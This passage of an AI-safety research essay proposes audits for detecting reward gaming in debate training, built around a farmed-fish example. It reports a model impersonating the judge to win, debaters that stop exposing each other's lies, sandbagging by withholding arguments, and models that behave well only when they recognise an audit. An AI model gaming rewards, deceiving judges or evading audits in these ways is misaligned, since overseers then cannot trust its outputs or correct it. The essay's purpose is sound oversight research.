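On the fish question, this remedy could leave nobody with a winning case. A's claim that buying farmed fish is wrong may depend on a few judgments about animals' pain, which B can overwrite to defeat the claim. If B claims that buying farmed fish isn't wrong, A can overwrite the judgments that support that claim. Wei Dai made a similar point in the comments on Irving's post, using the question of whether a given computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to any one program are such a tiny share of all answers that an attacker could overwrite them all. Having no winner may be the right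 result when a verdict depends on a few doubtful judgments, but it gives the experimenter nothing to reward.

UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. A would then try to block questions about jobs in fishing villages, and B would try to block questions about suffering. Somebody would have to decide which of them had found a real bias.

### Five audits

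An experimenter can look for gaming by changing something that shouldn't affect the scores, or something that should.

| Audit | What the experimenter does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped conclusions | Has judges score matched arguments for "wrong" and "not wrong" | Debaters earning reward for the judge's favorite conclusion |
| Planted errors | Inserts a false fact or a bad inference into a speech | Bluffing that judges miss, and debaters that cover for each other |
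| Hidden answers | Mixes in factual questions whose answers only she knows | Persuasion that works equally well for false claims |
| Fresh judges | Shows the debates to people who had no part in training | Tricks that work only on the training judges or on the model that predicts them |
| Early and late transcripts | Compares debates from the start and end of training | Gradual changes in style, such as more flattery or fewer concessions |

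Planted errors test both the judge and the opponent. Suppose the experimenter changes "thirty of the forty farms stun their fish" to "three of the forty" in one of A's speeches. If the judges' average score for A falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, their scores hardly depend on the facts. If B noticed such changes 80% of the time early in training and notices only 30% now, the debaters may have stopped checking each other. Irving and colleagues describe how this could happen innocently. Both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none to practice on, so whichever starts lying again first wins. The experimenter can also plant errors in moral reasoning, such as using "suffer" in two senses, because she can tell that the inference fails without knowing whether buying fish is wrong.

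For the fresh-judge audit, suppose the model predicting the judges' scores rates early debates at 0.60 and late ones at 0.85. If fresh judges rate them at 0.60 and 0.62, most of the apparent improvement comes from exploiting the model. If fresh judges also rate the late debates at 0.85, the debaters have become either better at arguing or better at fooling people in general. The hidden-answer questions help separate these explanations, but only on factual questions.

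Comparing early and late transcripts helped reveal gaming in the mathematics experiment. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, such as "The judge is convinced". These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic took part, it often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Similarly, growing use of "must" and "should" revealed gaming by the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on argument quality.

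Win rates can hide such changes, so Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. When a late debater beats early opponents, the experimenter has to read the transcripts to find out what it has learned.

Debaters might also hold back deliberately, for example by withholding a good argument so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers at UK AISI suggest training one debater further while its opponent stays fixed. If the opponent's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the opponent wasn't holding back. The test is weaker if the debater receiving the extra training is also holding back.

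The experimenter can also make her audits less informative by using them to choose between systems. Suppose 95 of every 100 training runs produce a debater that games the score, and the audits catch 90% of these and never reject an honest debater. All 5 honest debaters pass, but so do 9 or 10 of the others, so about two thirds of the debaters that pass are gaming the score in ways the audits don't detect. When a run fails, she should find out why instead of repeating the training until a run passes, and she should keep some audits in reserve.

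A debater that can recognize an audit may behave well only during audits. Hidden-answer questions are easy to recognize if they are the only ones an expert could settle. A debater could be scrupulous about how farms kill salmon, and so have a perfect record on the hidden answers, while still giving a slanted account of how much it matters. Attaching moral questions to the factual ones would make the audit harder to spot.

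None of the five audits would detect a bad moral argument that convinces everyone. Suppose A finds a mistaken argument about fish that convinces both the training judges and fresh ones, in either speaking order, and they are still convinced a week later. The argument contains no false facts, B can find no flaw in it, and the judges approve of how A used it. The audit results would be the same as if A had found a good argument.
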